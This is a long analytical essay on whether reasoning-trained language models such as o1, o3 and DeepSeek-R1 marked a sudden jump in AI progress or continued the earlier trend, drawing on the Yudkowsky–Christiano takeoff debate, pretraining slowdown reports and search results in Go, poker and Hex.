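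The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo and its successors. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their game results, and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After some adjustments, he settled on ten years. He attributed the lead to low investment in Go before DeepMind arrived, and expected fewer such surprises in fields where large companies already compete.

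By 2024 language models were a crowded industry. A large jump there would be harder for Christiano to explain than the one in Go, unless the industry had neglected reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Christiano said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if an algorithmic change had improved a model's loss on economically valuable tasks as much as making the model ten times larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is below that level, and only the top of its range reaches it. The estimate also concerns benchmark scores instead of loss. Christiano also said that he might expect one innovation of this size in any important task, so a single case would not have refuted him.

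Yudkowsky expected that getting beyond GPT-3 would take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought that more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. Reasoning training fits Christiano's description better, because R1-Zero kept its base model's architecture and changed what the training rewarded. But one of the hypothetical innovations Christiano listed was to have a model take random internal actions and train them by reinforcement learning, and Yudkowsky said that this sounded like a large one. A chain of thought is similar, except that the actions are written words.

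Neither Yudkowsky nor others who expect a sudden takeoff seem to have given a well-known verdict on whether o1, o3 or R1 was a jump of this kind. Applying his argument to these models is an inference, and it is hard to test because his view is consistent with any single trend breaking or holding. He said that he could not have picked Go in 2015 as the trend that would break, and that he would have had to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Christiano objected that someone who makes no distinctive predictions about the years before the most powerful systems cannot claim a better forecasting record.

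Yudkowsky warned that after any surprise, people can find a curve that passes through it and declare that it was on trend all along. For reasoning models, forecasts made before September 2024 should therefore count for much more than trend lines drawn afterwards.

### A jump from a different kind of AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that the decisive jump would come from a different kind of AI, not from language models. The history of reasoning models cannot test this forecast, whether their progress was smooth or sudden, because steady improvement in one kind of AI does not show when a different kind will arrive. Yudkowsky held a partly similar view in 2021. He thought that GPT-3 lacked a deep core of general intelligence and that simply enlarging it would not supply one.

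This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it cannot cite o1 as a sign that sudden progress is coming and has no reason to find smooth trends in language models reassuring. They can rely only on the general record of how often new technologies bring large jumps and on arguments about the nature of intelligence.

### What to expect if there was a jump

The jump reading has different implications for each of the five points that divide observers:

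| Point of dispute | Expected if reasoning models were a jump | Evidence against a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Careful forecasts from before September 2024 put the new scores much too late | Forecasters expected those scores at about the right time |
| Size | Scores rise years ahead of the earlier trend on many tests | Scores stay near the trend, or leave it on only a few tests |
| Cost in computing | Reasoning models stay well ahead when older models get the same total computing | The lead mostly disappears at equal computing |
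| Replication | Rivals have nothing comparable before o1, then gain about as much once they adopt the method | Several laboratories were already close to the same scores by other means |
| Source of the ability | Reasoning models solve problems that their base models fail in any number of attempts | Base models solve the same problems if they have enough attempts |

o3's high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier language models had mostly failed, fits the expectation about size.

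Reasoning models could still have been a jump even if rivals replicated them quickly. The same is true if reasoning training only released ability that the base model already had, because users may have had no practical way to reach that ability before. But if the scores were close to the earlier trend, or if older models could have matched them with the same amount of computing, then reasoning training was a new method that did not produce a jump in performance.

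## The case that reasoning models continued the trend

People who see reasoning models as a continuation of the trend usually agree that the method was new and important, but they point out that the earlier trend also depended on new methods. Scores rose before 2024 partly because developers trained larger models and partly because researchers kept finding better data, better network designs and ways to train on human feedback. Each discovery tends to help a lot at first and less later, so a trend can last for years only if new ones keep arriving. Anyone who projected the trend past September 2024 was therefore already assuming that somebody would find something as useful as reasoning training.

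A rough calculation gives this some support. If a company found one of Amodei's frequent 1.2x improvements every month, twelve would compound to about 9x in a year. Reasoning training, with a central estimate of 10x, would therefore equal about a year of these improvements. A step of that size would be visible in monthly data but easy to miss on a chart covering a decade.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, places reasoning in a longer history of new paradigms. The earlier ones are neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, and chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, followed by chain of thought in 2024. On this account, new paradigms have let developers keep improving results with more computing after the old paradigm no longer could. The next one would most likely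 start where language models stop working and continue at the same rate. This claim is bold because it rules out a change in the rate of progress as well as a sudden jump. The essay bases it on the historical pattern but does not compare rates of progress before and after each new paradigm.

### Why a weaker version usually comes first

The best-known argument for smooth progress, from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If that version is almost as useful, much of the impact arrives before the better one does.

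Investors make gradual progress more likely. Christiano argued that if a developer can raise a large sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because the earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

He defended this view against Yudkowsky on 14 and 15 September 2021, in a discussion that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published. In a further exchange that November he reduced it to two regularities: giant leaps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He allowed for exceptions to both, and he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a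 debate summary on Alexander's blog.

Christiano's formal forecast was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent, which the world economy has not come near. Reasoning models therefore cannot confirm or refute the forecast, but they test the argument behind it.

### Whether the steps to o1 and o3 were small enough

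Before reasoning training, users could ask a model to think step by step. This prompted chain of thought was the weaker version in Christiano's sense. It took little effort and was useful, but limited. In *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI notes that models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from being asked to think for longer, and that attempts to improve reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search had modest success.

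OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 show how large the next steps were. Percentages are hard to compare near 0 or 100, so the table uses the ratio of right to wrong answers with one attempt per question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Growth, GPT-4o to o1-preview | Growth, o1-preview to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.9 | 7.9x | 3.6x |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.7x | 1.2x |
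| MATH | 1.5 | 5.9 | 18 | 3.9x | 3.1x |

On all three tests, the largest step is from GPT-4o to o1-preview, when OpenAI introduced reasoning training. This is the step where Christiano's argument most needs an intermediate version, but the public never saw one. o1-preview itself gave little early warning of o1, because OpenAI published o1's scores the day it released o1-preview. The results for o3 followed three months later, and its ARC-AGI score was another large step.

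Progress was more gradual inside the laboratories than in public releases. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved over thousands of training steps, so a developer could have stopped training at many points and still had a working, though weaker, reasoning model.

There is also no sharp threshold of base-model ability below which reinforcement learning fails. It needs at least one success in a group of attempts, and the chance of getting one in 16 attempts is 1.6 per cent if the model solves the question once in a thousand tries, 15 per cent at once in a hundred, and 81 per cent at once in ten. A weaker base model would still have learned, but more slowly and at greater cost. As pretraining improved base models, reinforcement learning on their reasoning gradually became worth paying for.

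The order of events therefore fits Christiano's argument, but the spacing fits less well. When a weaker version exists only partway through a training run, nobody outside the company has time to use it or prepare for what follows. The cost is also a difficulty for his argument. He said in 2021 that he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. Ege Erdil, a colleague of the essay's author, estimated that the reinforcement learning phase of R1 cost only about $1 million, while leading developers often spend tens of millions on pretraining a single model. The $1 million covers only one phase of one project, and the research that made it possible, including the failed attempts at OpenAI and elsewhere, cost far more.

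Christiano can also reply that his argument is about economic value. He expected annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, to quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. A model that suddenly improves at competition mathematics may not improve as much in ways customers will pay for, so a jump on the AIME alone would not count against him.

### Epoch AI's case for continuity

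Epoch AI calls reasoning models "continuous with prior innovations", a claim mainly about how developers divide their computing. Toby Ord had described two ways reasoning models might upset that division. If the next hundredfold increase in computing went into answering users' questions instead of pretraining, each extra customer would cost more to serve, and smaller companies might find it easier to compete. Alternatively, developers might use most of their computing internally, with reasoning models writing training data for better ones.

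The essay predicted that the two effects would roughly cancel out. Researchers already knew several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, such as training a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. Erdil had concluded from the data on these methods that developers should typically spend about as much on internal development as on serving users.

A simple model shows why. Let T be the computing for development and I the computing for users, and suppose performance depends on

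a log T + b log I

For a fixed total, performance is highest when T ÷ I = a ÷ b. If a tenfold increase in either kind of computing helps equally, the best split is half and half. Spending 90 units on one and 10 on the other gives the same performance as spending 30 on each, because 90 × 10 = 30 × 30, so the uneven split wastes 40 units. If development helps twice as much, the best split is still only two to one. One kind of computing would dominate the budget only if a new method made it many times more effective than the other.

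This forecast is hard to check, because doing so requires knowing how each developer divided its computing before and after 2024. The author called it a guess and was open to revising it. Even if it proved right, it would be weak evidence about a jump, because a method could suddenly double every score without changing how developers divide their computing.

The essay makes a weaker case for continuity in capability than its reputation suggests. Its author called the success of reinforcement learning a "critical discovery" and expected a "huge leap" in mathematics like the one in Go before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In a forecast that has not yet come due, he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements more reliably than any human mathematician, given 30 days for each.

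He expected much slower progress on work that takes a lot of resources to check, such as video editing, and thought that AI agents able to replace office workers would come significantly later. The later rise in METR's time horizons is consistent with his view, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check the result. In the essay's account, then, progress is continuous across the economy as a whole, as AI takes over one kind of task after another, but it can be sudden on any one kind.

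### A new lineage can still give smooth performance

One participant in an online debate about future AI methods described reasoning models as arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, but also as "very continuous". The participant argued that inventors usually start with a poor version that improves a little on existing methods, then make better ones. Developers also test ideas on small models first, which spreads out the gains. But they do large training runs only occasionally, which can bunch the gains together again.

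The opponent in a related exchange objected that this mixes up two kinds of continuity. A technology's design can change completely while its performance rises smoothly. The opponent's instinctive guess about why these often happen together was that a new lineage starts out promising in theory but bad in practice, and people tinker with prototypes until one is slightly better than the best product of the old lineage. Only then does it enter the market, so buyers see a small improvement. Early guns, for instance, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate.

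This explanation predicts a change of slope. Suppose the old technology scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while the new one scores 40 and gains 30. The new one catches up after 2.4 years, at 112 points. The best score never jumps, but from then on it rises six times as fast. If the company waits another year to release the new technology, buyers see a jump of 25 points over the old one.

On competition mathematics, o1-preview looked like a delayed release because it had a large lead over GPT-4o. The explanation could still hold for general usefulness if longer waits for answers and higher costs offset part of the gain.

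### Whether any result could refute the view

If every discovery is counted as part of the trend after it happens, the continuity reading can never be shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky made this objection in November 2021 about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than earlier programs. He suggested that it falsified Christiano's view, and complained that Christiano seemed able to excuse any such case. One estimate put the gain over the most efficient version of its predecessor, MuZero, at about fourfold. Christiano answered that gains of 4x, 2x and 4x in successive years would not be shocking on a problem that few people worked on. He said that leaps become less likely as more people compete, but never impossible.

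That answer makes the view statistical, so a single case can weaken it but not refute it. It also leaves room to disagree about what counts as the problem. A leap by o1 counts heavily against Christiano if the problem is language modelling, but much less if it is the neglected field of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Defenders of continuity have to choose between these descriptions before seeing the result, or their view becomes unfalsifiable.

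Some defenders say in advance what would count as a jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defined a huge jump as at least two years of overall AI progress at once, or perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing. He put the chance of one before AI can fully automate AI research at about 10 per cent. At his rate, a tenfold gain equals about nine months of progress and a hundredfold gain about a year and a half. Reasoning training would then fall short of a huge jump even at the top of Epoch AI's range, although a 1,000-fold gain would have qualified. Greenblatt warned that a single number for effective compute may not mean much, but a new method could at least cross his threshold.

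A lasting change in the rate of progress would refute one version of the continuity reading, the claim in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm continues at the old rate. Christiano expects progress to accelerate, so a faster trend would fit his version if it built up gradually.

### What to expect if the trend continued

If reasoning models continued the earlier trend, the evidence on most of the five points should be the opposite of what a jump would produce. Forecasters who extended that trend should have been about right on timing, even if none of them named the method. Individual tests may depart from the trend, as some always do, but broad measures that combine many tests should stay near it.

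If reasoning models kept most of their lead over other models given the same total computing power, the method itself would have produced a large gain at once. Those who think the trend continued would then have to argue that gains of that size were already part of it.

If many groups were working on the same problem, as the argument assumes, OpenAI's rivals should have had partial versions of the method before o1 and caught up quickly. A long period in which only OpenAI could build such models would be strong evidence against the argument.

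The claim that reasoning models continued the trend depends least on whether training created new abilities. It fits most naturally with the view that training brought out abilities the models already had, but a trend made up of many innovations can include some that create new abilities, as long as those abilities start out weak and improve gradually.

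## The case that a new growth curve took over as pretraining slowed

A middle view is that reasoning training was a new source of progress, but overall progress stayed fairly steady because the new method made up for a slowdown in pretraining. The journalist Garrison Lovely took roughly this view in The Obsolete Newsletter in January 2025, writing that one paradigm might be stalling just as a faster one emerged. He noted that almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while OpenAI announced o3 about three and a half months after its predecessor.

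### How two S-curves can add up to a steady trend

A new method often improves slowly while researchers learn to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. On a chart this makes an S, the same sigmoid that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark scores, but with time in place of compute. Suppose each method can add at most 100 points to some index, and that its contribution in year t is

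points = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − m)))

where m is the year in which it has delivered half of its points. The old method has m = 4 and the new one m = 8. In the last column the new method comes two years late, with m = 10.

| Year | Old method | New method | Total | Total if the new method is two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 50 |
| 5 | 73 | 5 | 78 | 74 |
| 6 | 88 | 12 | 100 | 90 |
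| 7 | 95 | 27 | 122 | 100 |
| 8 | 98 | 50 | 148 | 110 |
| 9 | 99 | 73 | 172 | 126 |
| 10 | 100 | 88 | 188 | 150 |

When the new method arrives on time, the total rises by 22 to 26 points every year up to year 9, even though the old method's yearly gain falls from 23 points to about 1. Someone who saw only the total could not tell that one method had replaced another. When the new method is delayed, the total's yearly gain drops to 10 points in years 7 and 8, then recovers to 24 in year 10. That recovery could easily be mistaken for a jump, because the gain in that one year is more than twice the recent yearly gain.

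If the new method came two years earlier, the total would rise by 38 points a year in years 5 and 6. So S-curves produce a steady trend only when they are suitably spaced, and the model does not explain why they would be. It can also fit almost any history if curves can be added afterwards. Testing it on reasoning models requires separate evidence that pretraining was flattening.

### Reports that pretraining had stalled

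In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were disappointing the companies that built them. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, credits The Information with the first such report. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported that OpenAI had trained a very large model called Orion, which did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because of a lack of coding data. Orion so far seemed a smaller improvement over existing models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. The story also reported that Google's next Gemini was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Opus better than its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost. These accounts came from unnamed people, and Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress.

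Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling, said much the same on the record. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (*OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI*, 2024). That December, at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, he attributed this to limited data, saying that computing keeps growing but data does not because "we have but one internet" (Dastin, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* adds that he compared training data to fossil fuels and used an analogy from evolutionary biology to suggest that the field might find another way to scale. Sutskever had by then founded a company to work on an alternative, so he had a stake in this diagnosis. Amodei, by contrast, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said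 he would bet on their continuing, though he wasn't certain.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the prices in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Many observers were disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor.

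### Weaker returns, a pause in scaling or a cheaper alternative

Pretraining may have slowed because its returns had weakened, so that ten times the compute improved models less than it used to. Developers may instead have paused because they lacked the chips for a much larger run, or because they had found a more efficient use for the chips they had. Only weaker returns would mean that pretraining was near the top of its S-curve.

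GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, so it allows a rough test of whether scaling still brought the expected gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute should improve performance. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta had released them within eight months of each other, and their training methods probably differed little. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the Llama trend predicted, or better. The test uses one company's models to judge another's, but it is direct evidence against a general collapse in returns.

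GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because they compared it with a full GPT generation. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, and GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, but its tenfold increase was only half that step on a logarithmic scale. Returns may still have weakened for some kinds of work, as the reported shortage of coding data suggests.

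The case for a pause starts with how little scaling there had been. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Transformer calculates that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for months. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. One reader of Lovely's newsletter made the same objection to him in January 2025, pointing out that a decision to build a large training system takes one to two years to affect AI progress.

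Reasoning training was cheaper than scaling up pretraining. Before it, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training (all the training that follows). Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques cut the pretraining needed by a factor of ten, so a developer that spent $2 million on post-training with them would need about $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. Epoch AI also judged that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at about a hundredth of the cost.

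This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that the techniques were immature, that testing them on a large model takes a lot of time and computing, and that Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Its projected spending on computing for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it did not cut back on research as a whole.

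The pause and the cheaper alternative reinforce each other, because a company short of chips has more reason to use them where they help most. Together they explain GPT-5 even if the returns to pretraining did not fall. They also imply that pretraining would become attractive again once developers had more chips and reasoning training became expensive.

### Josh You's forecast

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in May 2025 how long reasoning training could keep producing gains with relatively little compute. OpenAI had shown that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covered only the reasoning stage, and it released o3 about four months after o1. That pace amounts to thousandfold growth a year. Total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year, so reasoning training would soon catch up with it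 and then have to slow to the same rate.

How soon depends on the starting point, which OpenAI had not disclosed. You used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide, because it scored about as well as o1. Its reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), about 20 per cent of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining its base model. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much. The time needed to close a gap of that size is

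years = log(gap) ÷ (log of yearly growth in reasoning compute − log of yearly growth at the frontier)

Using base-10 logarithms, the time until the two meet is 2.2 ÷ (3.0 − 0.6) years, or about 11 months. It would be 8 months if reasoning compute grows tenfold every three months, and 15 months if it grows tenfold every five. Josh You also expected the two to meet by about 2026, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

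Amodei had described the same opportunity in January 2025 as a "crossover point", at which spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a developer spent on reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well after less than 10²⁰ FLOP of it, partly because Microsoft had first trained the model on outputs from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

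You also listed ways the forecast could fail. Developers might run out of suitable problems to train on, or skills learned in mathematics and coding might not carry over to less clear-cut work. Progress might continue after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains.

The evidence on compute since then is indirect but fits the forecast. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that reasoning training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and Transformer reported later that year that the costs of post-training and pretraining were becoming comparable. Progress at the frontier did not slow afterward. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising, and GPT-6 Astra led it in September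 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

While introducing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026). Those years included o1 and o3, so his remark may reflect what OpenAI had hoped for more than a slowdown.

### What happened to pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Renewed gains in pretraining may be one reason progress did not slow. In late 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had spent two years improving reasoning and had "lost a little bit of muscle" in pretraining and other areas. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI was now rebuilding and still saw "a lot of room" in large-scale pretraining. Chen had an incentive to sound confident, because OpenAI seemed to have fallen behind Google and was developing a model called Garlic in response, according to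 Palazzolo's *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains*.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss support him. They stay level from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but this may be because OpenAI kept using the same base model. SemiAnalysis's *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o. If so, the flat line resembles the top of an S-curve but isn't evidence about the returns to a bigger base model.

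According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, that model was the first since GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI had trained a new base from scratch. thezvi points out that its loss was close to GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had thus reached that level by February 2025 and then gone back to a weaker base for more than a year, as one would expect if it had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

The acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured from February 2026 is even harder to reconcile with a method near its limit, because a logistic curve only flattens after its midpoint. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. However, the figures come from one company's own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on them without improving as much elsewhere. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it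 divides text into tokens, which may distort the earlier part of the series.

Mythos may be another result of larger pretraining. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its capabilities, includes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained it with about 10²⁷ FLOP and that pretraining drove much of the gain. You had not expected a pretraining run of that size before 2027. Anthropic's next Opus model, 4.7, returned to the trend from before Mythos, according to a comment on that analysis, which would make sense if Mythos owed its lead to its size. However, Anthropic has not confirmed the figure, and 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly in line with the long-run growth of training compute anyway.

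Sutskever's argument about data also looks too simple. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 44 times together if the two gains multiply. Even if there is only one internet, developers kept finding better ways to collect and filter its text. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less compute than the largest runs use, so the gains may not hold at the frontier.

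The S-curve reading is therefore only partly right about OpenAI. Reasoning training drove most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and late 2025, but pretraining seems to have stalled mainly because OpenAI was not trying to advance it. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described pretraining as "waiting for reasoning to catch up". By his account, developers switch methods as the relative returns change, and can go back to an old one.

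### Whether the timing was luck

Reasoning models arrived within months of the first reports that pretraining was slowing. If the timing was luck, the next slowdown could last for years, as in the last column of the table. But the timing may instead reflect what economists call induced innovation. When one method of making progress becomes expensive, people put more effort into finding another, so a replacement tends to appear when they need it.

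Press coverage at the time suggested that AI companies sought new methods because progress from pretraining had slowed. The title of Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* (2024) puts events in that order. The dates at OpenAI do not fit this account well. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) traces the company's reasoning project to Q*, which Reuters had reported in 2023. Orion's weak results date from the late summer of 2024, so they cannot have prompted the project.

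Part of the idea is older still. Noam Brown was working on poker programs by 2015, when one of them lost an 80,000-hand match against professionals. He later found that letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. His lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), give an economic reason for reasoning models: training had become expensive, while an ordinary ChatGPT query still cost less than a cent. Researchers could have seen that imbalance without waiting for pretraining to fail.

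This is compatible with a less reactive kind of induced innovation, in which companies expect a method to become too expensive and look for alternatives years ahead. Reuters reported that by November 2024 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were also working on their own versions of the technique, though some of that work may have been a response to OpenAI's o1.

Chen's account suggests that the slowdown in pretraining was partly a result of progress on reasoning, as well as a cause of it. If OpenAI neglected pretraining because reasoning was going so well, that would explain why the two coincided without assuming luck or a search for a replacement.

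One well-timed breakthrough is only weak evidence for induced innovation. If breakthroughs of this size arrive at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in a given two-year period is 1 − e^(−2/5), or 33 per cent. If induced innovation would make a timely breakthrough 80 per cent likely, observing one multiplies the odds of induced innovation over chance by only 0.80 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.4.

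Dated records of how many people and chips each company assigned to reasoning research would better show whether induced innovation or luck explains the timing. Under induced innovation, that effort should have grown as the expected returns to pretraining fell, and grown sooner at companies with less data or fewer chips. If the timing was luck, the effort should have followed individual researchers' interests, regardless of the state of pretraining. A longer history of technology would also help if it included methods that stalled with nothing to replace them, which people rarely list among the great paradigm shifts.

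The next slowdown will be a better test of whether investment produces a successor in time, because some of the search for one is already visible. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left leading AI companies to build alternatives to today's language models, even though there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Altman considers such bets against language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. If progress in language models stalls and one of these projects then takes over, luck will be a less convincing explanation, because people had already invested in finding a successor. If all the projects fail and progress stays slow for years, that would show money and effort cannot guarantee a successor on time.

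## Whether the shift could have been foreseen

An AI company can prepare a successor to pretraining years ahead only if someone foresees it. By September 2024, researchers had been publishing evidence for about seven years that AI systems do better when they compute more before acting, and several people had predicted that this would also work in language models. The published forecasts were good on the direction of progress, fairly good on how much the method would help, and poor on when it would work.

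### What search added in games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that suggests moves with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated the program with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, which made it weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. With search, the program's rating was 5,185. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so this difference implies odds of about 200,000 to one that the full program would beat the network alone.

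Poker needed a different kind of search. Brown's lecture slides describe the yearly contest between poker programs as a competition to build bigger models. His team's program Claudico, which followed that approach, lost in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Its successor, Libratus, beat top professionals in 2017. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve in advance. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore had Libratus prepare a rough strategy for the whole game and work out a finer one during each hand.

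This is hard because the best play in one part of poker can depend on parts that the players never reach. Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin game. One player sees how a coin landed and either sells it or lets the opponent guess. If a coin that landed heads sells for more than one that landed tails, the opponent should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. If tails sells for more, the opponent should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing are the same. A program that analysed only the guessing could not find the right strategy.

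*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls this search during play the key breakthrough behind Libratus. The effect was so large that Brown thought it was a bug, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Noam Brown stuns TED AI conference*. His figure of 100,000 for the equivalent increase in model size is at the top of the range he gave elsewhere. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, he put the benefit of thinking in poker and two other games at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

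### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training a search could replace. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method, which took only about 500 GPU-hours, then varied how many positions the finished models searched before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut inference compute about 15-fold without weakening play. Read in reverse, the exchange rate is

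training multiple = (inference multiple)^0.85

because 15^0.85 is about 10. It gives these equivalents over the range that Jones tested:

| Increase in search per move | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|
| 15x | 10x |
| 64x | 34x |
| 225x | 100x |
| 512x | 200x |

Whether extra training or extra search takes less compute depends on how many moves the model plays. Suppose training takes as much compute as a million moves without extra search. Ten times the training adds as much compute as nine million such moves, while 15 times the search adds as much as 14 such moves to every move played. Extra search therefore takes less compute overall until the model has played about 640,000 moves, after which extra training does.

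The result surprised Jones, who had thought inference compute was so much cheaper than training compute that one could not easily replace the other. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. He had also wondered whether performance would jump suddenly when a model learned something important, but it rose smoothly. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) showed that a curve fitted to part of his inference data accurately predicted the rest.

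The Hex experiments were therefore good evidence that inference scaling could be smooth and predictable. Some people at leading AI companies knew about them early, since Jones credits the idea of measuring the trade-off between training and inference compute to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. But Hex has a short list of legal moves, exact rules that a program can simulate, and a clear winner. Written reasoning has no short list of moves, and a program can check the result only for some problems. Nobody had shown that the rate of trade-off measured in Hex would also hold for written reasoning.

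### Reasoning in language models before o1

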